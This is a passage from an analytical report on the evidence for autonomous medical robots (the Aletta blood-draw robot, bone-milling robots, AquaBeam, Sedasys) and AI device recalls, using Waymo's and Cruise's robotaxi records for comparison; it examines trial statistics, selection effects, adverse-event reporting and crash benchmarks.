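Before a blood draw, a supervisor loads a cartridge of labelled tubes into Aletta. The patient rests an arm in the machine, and either the patient or the supervisor presses a button. Aletta first shines near-infrared light on the arm. In *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device*, a podcast about the trial, Giesen (2026) explains that the machine uses this light to model the arm and set a starting position for an ultrasound probe. Luuk Giesen is Vitestro's chief medical officer and the lead author of the trial paper.

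The decision to use the needle depends on the ultrasound images, which show each vein's depth, diameter and direction. With near-infrared light alone, the machine would miss deep veins and have to turn away many patients with obesity. A third check uses Doppler ultrasound, which detects the direction of blood flow from the change in pitch of reflected sound. This lets the machine tell arteries from veins, because blood in the arm flows towards the hand in arteries and back in veins.

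Aletta attempts a blood draw only if a vein meets its criteria for size, depth and orientation. It then tightens a tourniquet, inserts the needle, fills and mixes the tubes and puts on a bandage, all in about two and a half minutes. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches and the draw stops. Other sensors can pause the machine and alert the supervisor.

Aletta can therefore check whether a patient is within its operating domain before it does anything irreversible, while a gallbladder robot often can't do this until the operation is under way. Stopping is also much less dangerous for Aletta's patients, because a blood draw that ends early leaves a small hole in a vein, which pressure will close.

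A trained phlebotomist still supervises the robot, according to the FDA (2026). The supervisor starts each session, stays available, confirms that the tubes filled in the correct order and checks that each is full enough. The order matters because additives from one tube can contaminate the next and distort the test result. Albert (2025) reports that Vitestro wants to connect the robot to laboratories' computer systems, so that software can check the order of the tubes and the patient's identity. These checks are part of a phlebotomist's work, but a success rate for needle insertion doesn't include them, even though putting the wrong name on a tube could do more harm than missing a vein.

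### The ADOPT trial

The main published evidence comes from a trial called ADOPT. Its first registry entry, *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing (ADOPT)* (2023), describes several phases during which Vitestro would keep improving the machine. In most of the early phases, patients had a robotic draw as well as their usual manual one, but in a later phase the robotic draw replaced the manual one.

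*First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026), an epocrates synopsis for clinicians, describes an industry-funded trial of the robot in three Dutch outpatient departments during 2025. Giesen and colleagues published the results in *Clinical Chemistry* in 2026. In this single-arm trial, every participant was assigned to the robot, and the researchers compared the results with published rates for phlebotomists. Giesen names the sites as Amsterdam University Medical Center, St. Antonius Hospital and OLVG, and says staff invited patients at random when they arrived for a blood test.

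Aletta examined 1,743 patients and found no suitable vein in 110 of them, who went to a phlebotomist. It drew blood at the first attempt, or "first stick", from 94.5% of the other 1,633. The identity from the start of this report gives

overall success = (1,633 / 1,743) × 0.945 = 0.937 × 0.945 ≈ 88.5%,

which is also the overall figure in the synopsis. Out of every 1,000 patients examined, the robot would succeed with 885, miss with about 52 and decline 63. Vitestro (2026) states in its announcement that the 94.5% applies "when a suitable vein was identified", but it doesn't give the number of patients declined.

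Even the 88.5% figure covers only patients who met the trial's entry criteria. According to its registry entry, the trial excluded anyone under 16, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone unable to follow instructions or position an arm. It also excluded any arm with a tattoo, swelling, a bruise, a healed burn or extensive scarring in the crook of the elbow, though a patient could take part with the other arm if it was suitable. Phlebotomists draw blood from people in all these groups, sometimes from the back of the hand.

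Patients can also refuse the robot. After their robotic draw, 18% said they would prefer a person next time. If a person drew blood from all of them, and the robot succeeds as often with them as with other patients, the share of draws the robot completes successfully would fall from 88.5% to about 73%. A hospital working out how many phlebotomists it needs would have to count these patients, even though their refusal isn't a failure of the machine.

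About 0.6% of draws, or roughly ten, led to an adverse event. All were mild, and the most common were fainting reactions. If none of the 1,633 patients had a serious injury, the equation for failure-free tests puts the true rate below about 0.18%, or one in 545. That bound is loose for a procedure as common as a blood test. If the robot caused lasting nerve damage once in 10,000 draws, a trial of this size would have an 85% chance of including no cases. The registry entry also lists only a week of planned passive follow-up, so researchers would mostly learn of delayed problems from patients who reported them.

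*Haemolysis*, in which red blood cells burst and spill their contents, can also make a blood sample useless. It occurred in 0.3% of the robot's samples, and Clinical Trials Arena gives 2% as a professional benchmark for good practice. Giesen says the rate was also very low compared with manual draws at the same hospitals. This is a better comparison than one with published rates, because samples from the same hospital go through the same handling and laboratory. But the robot may have had an advantage if its patients had better veins.

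### Results that changed from one report to the next

Vitestro reported results from ADOPT at three stages, and some of them changed considerably.

| Reported | First-stick success | Success in patients who say they are difficult to draw from | Haemolysis | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first confirmatory and follow-on phases (609 patients) | 95% | Not given | 0.6% | 1.3%, all mild |
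| 2025, interim results | 95% | 99% | Below 0.1% | None related to the device |
| 2026, journal paper (1,633 patients) | 94.5% | 92.7% | 0.3% | 0.6%, all mild |

The overall success rate barely changed, but the rate for difficult patients fell from 99% to 92.7%. Percentages from small subgroups are unstable, and the machine and the patients may have changed between reports. Albert reports that in 2025 a Vitestro executive compared the 99% with a manual rate of 75% to 80%. Anyone who relied on that comparison would have overestimated the robot's advantage.

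The definition of success can also change. In the early phases, a draw counted as successful if any blood flowed into the tubes at the first attempt. For the phase in which the robot replaced the phlebotomist, the registry entry requires every tube to be full enough, with no second puncture, which is closer to what a laboratory needs. A draw that filled only two of three tubes would count as a success only under the earlier definition.

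ADOPT is still growing. The 2023 plan was for 13,618 participants, and ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing* now lists 44,658. If one draw in 10,000 caused nerve damage, a trial of that size would have about a 99% chance of recording at least one case, provided that nearly all participants had a robotic draw and somebody recorded any injury. But if Vitestro keeps improving the machine, some of the trial's results won't apply to the newest version.

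### Whether phlebotomists do better

According to the synopsis, trained American phlebotomists succeed on the first stick 93% to 97% of the time, so Aletta's 94.5% seems about equal. At Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, the manual rate is about 92%, and Albert writes that the robot would be an improvement. In both comparisons, the robot's rate covers only accepted cases, while the people may have attempted nearly everyone.

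The robot's apparent improvement over phlebotomists could come entirely from the patients it declines. Suppose it declined 6.3% of Northwestern's patients, the same share as in the trial, and phlebotomists succeeded at the first attempt with only half of those. To reach 92% overall, the phlebotomists would have to succeed with 94.8% of the remaining patients, slightly more than the robot's 94.5%. If the hospital used the robot on every patient it accepted and left the rest to phlebotomists, overall first-stick success would be 91.7%, almost the same as before. The figure of one half is invented, but it is a fairly mild assumption.

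The comparison is even less certain for patients with difficult veins. Manual success usually runs from 75% to 85%, according to epocrates, and the robot achieved 92.7%, but these are the patients in whom a machine is most likely to find no suitable vein. MLO's *Vitestro shares trial results at WorldLab 2024* (2024) reports that 20% of participants in an earlier phase of ADOPT were difficult to puncture. If the same share applied to the 1,743 patients, about 349 of them were difficult, and the robot's overall success with that group would depend on how many of the 110 declined patients belonged to it.

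| Difficult patients among the 110 declined | Robot's success with all difficult patients | Manual success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 75–85% |
| 22 (the same proportion as in the whole group) | 87% | 75–85% |
| All 110 | 63% | 75–85% |

The robot's true rate probably lies between those in the second and third rows, so it could be better or worse than a person's. Manual rates may have a similar gap, since a phlebotomist who sees no promising vein may fetch a colleague before trying. To find out which is better, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to a robot or a phlebotomist before anyone looked at their veins, and then count every patient.

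It would also help to record how easily phlebotomists drew blood from the 110 patients afterwards. If most draws were easy, the robot's criteria were too strict, and Vitestro could perhaps relax them. If phlebotomists struggled too, the criteria were good at identifying difficult patients.

Giesen argues that the subgroup results are strong evidence that patients' characteristics make little difference to the robot's performance. He has a good case for the patients the robot accepted, since success was 93.4% in those over 65 and 97.4% in those with obesity. But the success rate excludes patients the robot declined, so a hospital with older or sicker patients could see the same 94.5% even if the robot declined many more people.

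*Intelligent blood collection robot* reports a similar puncture success rate, 94.3%, for another blood-drawing robot, used on 6,255 patients in Shanghai. These patients had all agreed to use the robot, so they too were a selected group. The original study, *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2023), also compared robotic and manual samples from 154 volunteers. Some of the researchers worked for a surgical robot company. Together, the two projects make it fairly clear that a robot can hit a vein it has chosen about as often as a person can, but neither percentage includes people on whom the robot never attempted a puncture.

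### What the FDA authorised

The FDA allows Aletta, a robot, to draw blood only from adults in outpatient settings. A supervisor trained in phlebotomy must oversee it, and may oversee up to three machines at once. Aletta is also hard to use for hospital inpatients because it is too large to move easily between rooms.

The FDA states that Aletta's success rate is comparable to or better than that of trained phlebotomists "when it proceeds with a stick". This wording accurately limits the claim to the cases the robot accepts. The agency also says that the evidence covered patients with different skin tones and states of health, and patients who reported having difficult veins. According to epocrates, nobody has yet published the clinical data that the agency reviewed, so outsiders can't work out what share of patients Aletta accepts.

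Aletta went through the De Novo route for new types of device and is subject to special controls on labelling, performance testing and clinical testing. These controls could become important for later machines, because if they require manufacturers to report how many patients a robot declines, hospitals will be able to compare competing products properly.

By requiring a trained phlebotomist, the FDA also settled whether the supervisor could be someone with no experience of drawing blood, a question Vitestro had been exploring. Mayo Clinic's *Vitestro Human Factors Testing* lists two groups of 15 people who would try out the supervisor's role, one of phlebotomists and one of people with a high school diploma and no experience of drawing blood. Someone in the second group might learn to run the machine well enough, but could not take over when it found no vein, as a phlebotomist could.

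That fallback takes up staff time. Suppose three machines each handle ten patients an hour. At the trial's rates, between three and four of those 30 patients would still need a person to draw their blood, unless the robot tried again after a miss. If each manual draw took five minutes, the supervisor would spend about 17 minutes of every hour on them while the three machines kept running. A clinic might need a second phlebotomist for those patients. Even so, two people could serve 30 patients an hour, compared with 24 if they drew all the blood by hand, which would be useful in a shortage of phlebotomists.

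### Bone-milling robots

The oldest of the three earlier machines is Robodoc, which first milled a patient's thigh bone in 1992. In a hip replacement, the surgeon hollows out the top of the thigh bone so that the stem of the artificial joint fits tightly. With Robodoc, the surgeon planned the cavity on a scan and clamped the bone in place, and the robot cut the cavity. Current bone-milling machines divide the work the same way, as Gumbs and colleagues describe.

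Matthias Honl led a randomised trial of robot-assisted hip replacement in Germany and published it in 2003. The researchers assigned 74 patients to the robot and 80 to surgery by hand. In 13 of the 74 robot operations, or 18%, the system failed and the surgeon finished by hand. Among the 61 patients whose operations the robot completed, 11 later dislocated the new hip, compared with 3 of the 80 assigned to surgery by hand. Eight of the 61 needed another operation because of repeated dislocation or a severe limp.

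The robot had cut the bone accurately. Honl's team thought the dislocations came from damage to the muscles around the hip, which hold the joint in place. The plan described the bone but not these muscles, so an assessment limited to how well the cavity matched the plan would have rated the robot highly despite the dislocations.

By the time a trial of 154 people found that Robodoc raised the rate of dislocation, surgeons in Germany had used the robot on thousands of patients, many of whom later sued. Earlier studies had mostly looked at how well the implant fit. The trial detected the problem because dislocation was common in the robot group. If the robot had raised the dislocation rate from 4% to only 6%, a trial that small would almost certainly have missed it, and only long-term records of many patients could have revealed it.

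Robotic bone milling survived, and the FDA cleared Robodoc for hips in 2008 and a successor for knees in 2019. Machines of this kind are among the few that Lee and colleagues graded at level 3. With most robots now used in joint replacement, however, the surgeon holds the cutting tool and the robot stops it from leaving the planned area.

### The AquaBeam waterjet

The AquaBeam robot treats men whose enlarged prostate blocks the flow of urine. A surgeon inserts a thin instrument through the urethra, views the prostate on ultrasound and marks on a screen which tissue to remove. The robot then moves a high-pressure jet of salt water along that outline and cuts the tissue away in a few minutes. The surgeon holds down a foot pedal throughout, and releasing it stops the jet.

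The main trial, WATER, had a much stronger design than ADOPT. It randomly assigned 116 men to AquaBeam and 65 to the standard operation, in which a surgeon cuts the tissue away with an electrically heated loop. The men didn't know which treatment they had received. After six months, symptoms had improved by about 17 points on a 35-point scale with the robot and 15 with the standard operation. Complications of the kinds the researchers had specified in advance affected 26% of the men treated with the robot and 42% of the others. Among sexually active men, 10% lost the ability to ejaculate after the robotic treatment, compared with 36% after the standard operation, probably because the surgeon's outline spares the tissue involved.

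WATER enrolled only men with prostates of 30 to 80 millilitres. The manufacturer then ran a second trial, without a comparison group, in 101 men with prostates of 80 to 150 millilitres. It thus treated larger prostates as a separate case that needed its own evidence. Bleeding was a concern because water cuts without sealing blood vessels as heat does. Surgeons control the bleeding by pressing on the area with a balloon or sealing the vessels by hand, so a person still handles the main complication.

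The FDA granted AquaBeam De Novo authorisation in 2017, and the manufacturer introduced a successor in 2024. The 116 men in the trial were too few to reveal rare harms. If none of them had a particular injury, its true rate could still be about 2.5%.

### Why Sedasys ended

Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine, gave patients the sedative propofol during examinations of the bowel or stomach. Too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and in the United States an anaesthesia professional often gives it. With Sedasys, a clinician chose the starting dose. The machine then monitored oxygen, breathing and heart rate, and every so often it asked the patient, through an earpiece, to squeeze a handset. If the patient responded too slowly or oxygen fell, the machine reduced or stopped the drug.

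In the main trial, which Daniel Pambianco and colleagues published in 2011, 496 patients had Sedasys and 504 had the usual sedation. The Sedasys patients spent less time with low oxygen and recovered faster, and 5.8% of them had adverse events, compared with 8.7% of the others. But the endoscopy team gave the usual sedation by hand and used different drugs, so part of the benefit may have come from propofol, the drug Sedasys gives, rather than from the machine. The trial did not compare Sedasys with an anaesthetist giving propofol.

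The FDA rejected Sedasys in 2010 and approved it in 2013, but only for relatively healthy adults. An anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 after poor sales.

Sedasys failed for several reasons. Anaesthetists' organisations had opposed it, and many doctors and patients preferred deeper sedation than it could provide. The terms of approval also reduced how much a hospital could save by buying the machine, because the hospital still needed an anaesthetist for the sickest patients and had to keep one nearby in case a healthy patient stopped breathing. Sedasys could stop the drug but could not open an airway. It had done well on accepted cases in its trial, but it didn't replace enough of the practitioner's work to pay for itself.

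Aletta is also used only on a restricted group of patients, with a trained person close by. Its prospects may still be better, because one phlebotomist can oversee three machines, blood tests are extremely common, and each declined patient takes a few minutes of someone's time. If the supervisor were usually busy with declined patients, the saving would shrink in the same way.

### What made these tasks easier to automate

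The table compares the four machines with gallbladder removal.

| Task | How the plan is made | What keeps the target in place | What happens if the machine stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing blood (Aletta) | Software chooses a vein from a scan just before inserting the needle | The arm rests in the machine | Pressure closes a small hole |
| Milling bone | A surgeon plans the cavity on an earlier scan | A clamp holds rigid bone | The surgeon can finish by hand |
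| Removing prostate tissue (AquaBeam) | A surgeon outlines the tissue on ultrasound | The instruments hold the prostate fairly steady | The surgeon can control bleeding and finish by hand |
| Sedation (Sedasys) | A clinician sets a dose and the machine adjusts it | Nothing; the patient's condition keeps changing | The drug wears off within minutes, but the patient may need help breathing |
| Removing a gallbladder | The surgeon revises the plan as the anatomy appears | Little; soft tissue moves and changes shape | It depends on the moment; an artery may be bleeding |

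The first three machines carry out a plan that is complete before they cut or puncture anything, and their target mostly stays in its planned position. Radiosurgery, as Gumbs and colleagues describe it, works the same way, with a robotic platform aiming a planned dose of radiation at a target in the brain. For the bone and prostate machines, a surgeon has also dealt with unusual patients beforehand, by choosing another treatment or adjusting the plan. Good trial results for these machines are therefore little evidence of whether a robot could make those decisions.

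Aletta goes further by deciding itself whether an arm is suitable, which it can do because a scan shows nearly everything needed for the decision. Sedasys had no complete plan, but giving less of the drug was the right response in most emergencies. Gallbladder surgery allows neither a complete plan at the start nor a single safe response to emergencies.

These features explain past successes better than they predict the limits of future machines. A robot that reliably updated its plan as the tissue moved would not need a clamp. The clipping step in the invented specification has some of these features, since a surgeon prepares the duct and the robot can safely wait before the first clip. If a surgical robot that learned by imitation reaches a clinical trial soon, the trial will probably test a step like that one.

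## Records of systems in everyday use

Some harms are too rare for a trial to detect, and doctors usually learn of them only after the machine goes on sale, if at all. Hospitals don't yet use robots that learned surgery by imitation, so the closest records are of robots that surgeons control, medical devices that contain AI, and driverless taxis. The taxis are included because they have done a skilled and dangerous job unsupervised for longer than any surgical machine.

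### What reports about surgical robots contain

American manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that one of their devices may have killed or seriously injured someone, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, searched it for surgical robots and found 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, including 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths.

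| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Instruments sparked, or their insulating covers burned | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Instruments moved or switched on or off unintentionally | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| The system reported an error | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| The video failed or blurred | 275 | 18 | 0 |

Surgeons finished the operation without the robot in 62% of cases where the system reported an error and in 53% of cases where the video failed. A robot operating alone would need a surgeon nearby in case of the same faults.

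From 2007 to 2013, there were 52 reported deaths per 100,000 robotic operations on the heart, chest, head and neck, compared with 6 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Reported injuries differed much less, at 91 and 71 per 100,000. The difference in deaths can't be attributed to the robot alone, because heart operations are more dangerous whoever does them, and Alemzadeh and colleagues had no matching figures for surgeons working without a robot. They also had to estimate the number of heart, chest, head and neck operations by subtracting operations in the other specialties from the total.

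Later studies are narrower. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 521 reports about robot-assisted hip replacements from 2017 to 2021 (*Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*). Hardware failures during surgery made up 56% of the events. Another group collected 4,568 reports about the da Vinci robot from 2013 to 2023 to train software to sort reports (*Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot*). Of these, 46% described harm to a patient, but because the reports were collected as training examples, that percentage isn't an estimate of how often robots harm people. The review *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* still treats the 2000 to 2013 study as the most comprehensive.

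### Why the reports give neither a rate nor a cause

Manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98% of the MAUDE reports on surgical robots that Alemzadeh and colleagues found, so the common criticism that MAUDE is unreliable because reporting is voluntary mostly does not apply to these robots. But a manufacturer can report only the problems it hears about, and hospitals have little reason to mention a problem that they blame on the patient's anatomy or the surgeon.

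The reports leave out most conversions, in which the surgeon switches to another technique. In gynaecology, urology and general surgery, they include about 29 conversions per 100,000 robotic operations, or 0.03%. British surgeons converted 3.4% of their keyhole gallbladder removals, about a hundred times that rate. The operations differ, but surgeons usually convert because of what they find in the patient. A database of device problems will miss nearly all of those cases, which are the ones that matter most in judging whether a robot could replace a surgeon.

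Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. Reports of all kinds averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations from 2004 to 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013, while reported injuries and deaths stayed near 83 per 100,000. The robots may have broken down more often without hurting more people, or manufacturers may have begun reporting faults they had previously ignored. Alemzadeh and colleagues sensibly treat the counts as lower bounds.

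A report doesn't establish that the robot caused the harm. One da Vinci report describes a patient who died after the surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, but the robot may have worked perfectly.

### AI in surgical navigation

The same uncertainty affects a current dispute about sinus surgery. The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons see where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its maker Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software. Reports of problems rose from eight before the change to about 100 after it, according to *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*, Tom's Hardware's summary of a February 2026 Reuters investigation. Patients who are suing allege that Acclarent accepted only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

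Integra LifeSciences, which bought TruDi in 2024, said there was no credible evidence that the AI had caused injuries. It told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during surgery in which something went wrong, as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Last Person You Want Handling Your Surgery Is a Hallucinating Robot*. The FDA also warns that such reports often lack detail and can't be used alone to assign blame, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026).

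Integra is right about what the reports can prove, but a twelvefold rise in their number still needs an explanation. If surgeons used TruDi twelve times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation didn't change. If use only doubled, reports per operation rose sixfold, and either the software or people's willingness to report problems must have changed. To find out, investigators would need the number of operations in each period and a comparison of where the software showed the instrument with where it was.

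Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about AI-enabled devices from 2021 to October 2025, and at least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software or algorithms, according to Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The total includes faults unrelated to AI, such as a cracked casing, so it is weak evidence about the AI itself.

### Recalls of devices that use AI

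Recalls are firmer evidence because somebody has decided that the product needs correcting. A recall can mean removing a device from hospitals, updating its software or changing its label. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, half of those within 458 days of authorisation. Many of the others had been on the market only briefly, so the eventual share recalled will be higher.

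Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. This link, and the argument it offers for requiring trials, weakened when Ren and colleagues allowed for other differences between devices. Devices with missing information about clinical studies then had an estimated 1.39 times the hazard of recall of those with a study, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

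The clearest difference was that 2.1% of software sold by itself was recalled, compared with 12.1% of software combined with hardware. Surgical robots belong to the second group, but 692 of the 903 devices were for radiology, and few of them do anything like moving an instrument inside a patient. The most commonly reported problem among the recalled devices was with how people used them, such as in ways the manufacturer did not expect.

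Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* reports that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 182 recalls to 60 AI-enabled devices, an average of about three per device, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recall counts don't measure how many patients a device harmed, and a company that looks hard for faults may issue more recalls than one that doesn't.

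### Waymo's record

Driverless taxis are much better documented because outsiders can count both the crashes and the miles. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

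Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below come from its published differences, and the ranges are 95% intervals calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
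| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

These counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The largest reduction was at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. It had 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. Rear-end crashes showed a smaller reduction, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

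An earlier peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found a similar pattern over Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, found that injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than the benchmark for any of the eleven crash types they compared.

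### How the human benchmark was built

Waymo's comparison depends on estimating how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets. Its researchers used police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where the cars operate, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

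The injury benchmark also adjusts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police don't hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The researchers could not match the benchmark by time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

In San Francisco, the choice of streets greatly affects the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated a human rate of 1.27 in an independent preprint, *Rise of the machines*, using police records from ordinary roads across the whole urban area. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below the first figure but only 47% below the second. The adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a small part of the gap between the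 two human rates. Most of it probably comes from the weighting towards dense streets and from how the two teams located crashes.

The lower human rate isn't necessarily fairer, since it includes driving in quiet suburbs and leaves out unreported crashes. But the example shows that a 90% reduction depends on the benchmark as well as the car.

### What independent researchers found

To account for unreported human crashes, Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, removed minor crashes from the robotaxis' records. Companies used to have to report even trivial contact, while people rarely call the police about a scrape. The team read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them.

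The comparison with human drivers covered 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but this figure is based on only two crashes. They were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, though chance could explain that difference. Three cyclist crashes are too few to show whether Waymo cars are safer or more dangerous for cyclists than human drivers are.

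Teoh and colleagues judged the reports by reading them, which is subjective, but their result agrees in direction with Waymo's own analysis. The result applies only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies don't have to publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

Critics also ask whether Waymo's cars injure fewer people partly because they often have nobody inside. About half of the 64 cars were empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared driverless and human-driven vehicles in crashes severe enough to cause at least a visible injury, open an airbag or require a tow. Somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless vehicle had people inside, the figure was 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. Jang compared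 how severe crashes were, not how often they happened, so this doesn't mean that empty vehicles explain 42% of Waymo's lower crash rate.

Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer because empty seats can't explain the drop in airbag crashes, though they may explain some of the drop in injuries.

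Teoh and colleagues raise a different objection, that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A car can beat that average without matching an alert, sober person. Waymo cites research with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, that partly answers this objection. Injury claims were 92% less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% less frequent than for recent models, which have better safety equipment. The comparison with recent models accounts for the weaker safety equipment in older cars, but it doesn't separate careful drivers from careless ones.

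### Whether the miles are enough for deaths

Waymo says its mileage doesn't yet support a conclusion about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in its first 50 million miles. Human drivers had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles on the same kinds of road. At that rate, 1.1 would be expected in 50 million miles, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about a third of the time.

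Waymo's 271.3 million miles to June 2026 are well short of the about 435 million that RAND's calculation requires if there has been one death. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was blameless.

The combined data on crashes causing serious injury or death are good evidence that Waymo's cars prevent severe harm overall, and some of that benefit probably extends to deaths. But fatal crashes can have different causes from other serious crashes, and the cars' software has changed many times over the miles recorded, so there isn't yet enough evidence for a claim about deaths in particular.

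### Failures that people rarely make

A few incidents attracted more attention than hundreds of ordinary crashes because the right response seemed obvious. In September 2025, for example, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus while children got off. In the United States, traffic generally has to wait when a school bus puts out its stop arm and flashes its red lights, because a child may cross the road. The car had stopped at first, and Waymo said it had been leaving a driveway partly blocked by the bus and could not see the lights or the stop arm.

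In Austin, the school district's bus cameras recorded Waymo cars illegally passing school buses about 20 times in autumn 2025, and an awkward viewpoint could not explain all of these cases. In one, a child was still in the road. Nobody was hurt. A competent driver would have waited until the stop arm folded, even if the lane looked clear. Waymo updated its software in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, but the district recorded more illegal passes afterwards, and federal investigators opened an inquiry in January 2026. This supports Koopman's warning that retraining on a known problem may not fix it.

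Human drivers also illegally pass stopped school buses. An association of American school transport officials estimates from one-day counts that they do so some 40 million times a year. That is about 12 times per million miles driven, and nobody has published a properly matched rate for Waymo. Waymo's violations were unusual for their repetition. Austin officials said they rarely caught the same person twice, whereas Waymo's cars all used essentially the same software and kept making the same mistake.

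On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop. The company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

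Waymo's cars could handle a single traffic light that had lost power, but when hundreds went out at once, the cars' requests for confirmation overwhelmed the staff who answered them. Most human drivers would have taken turns and edged through the intersections. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could proceed with fewer confirmations, and by revising its emergency procedures.

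In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today, which notes that such delays rarely appear in the data that companies report to the government. Crash statistics hardly capture these events because the car may not touch anyone, but a patient could still die because of the delay.

The worst of these cases involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and lost track of the woman. The car then began to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

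Even an alert driver might have hit the woman, but a driver who had felt the impact and seen her disappear under the car would have kept it still and got out to look. The Cruise car pulled over, which is usually the safe response to a fault, and injured her further by dragging her. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after this kind of crash. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

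None of these cases contradicts the evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In an invented example, a driverless fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, and 0.1 of the 0.67 comes from blunders that an attentive person would almost never make. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would have about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but such blunders would cause about 27 of the crashes it did have. The fleet would be much safer on average, but the people injured in those 27 crashes would probably have been unharmed with a competent driver.

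Strange failures deserve more attention than their number suggests, because they show that the system lacks something that may matter in other situations. They can also happen to many machines on the same day, as in the power cut. Someone concerned only with total injuries could still reasonably choose the fleet.

### How far the driving record can guide surgery

Surgeons do far fewer operations than drivers drive miles, but each operation is much riskier than a mile of driving. Human drivers would have had 1,024 injury crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Surgeons would injure that many bile ducts in about 341,000 gallbladder removals, less than half the number done in the United States each year. Robots could build up a comparable record within months, but only if they were already doing most of these operations. For a rare cancer operation, there would never be enough cases.

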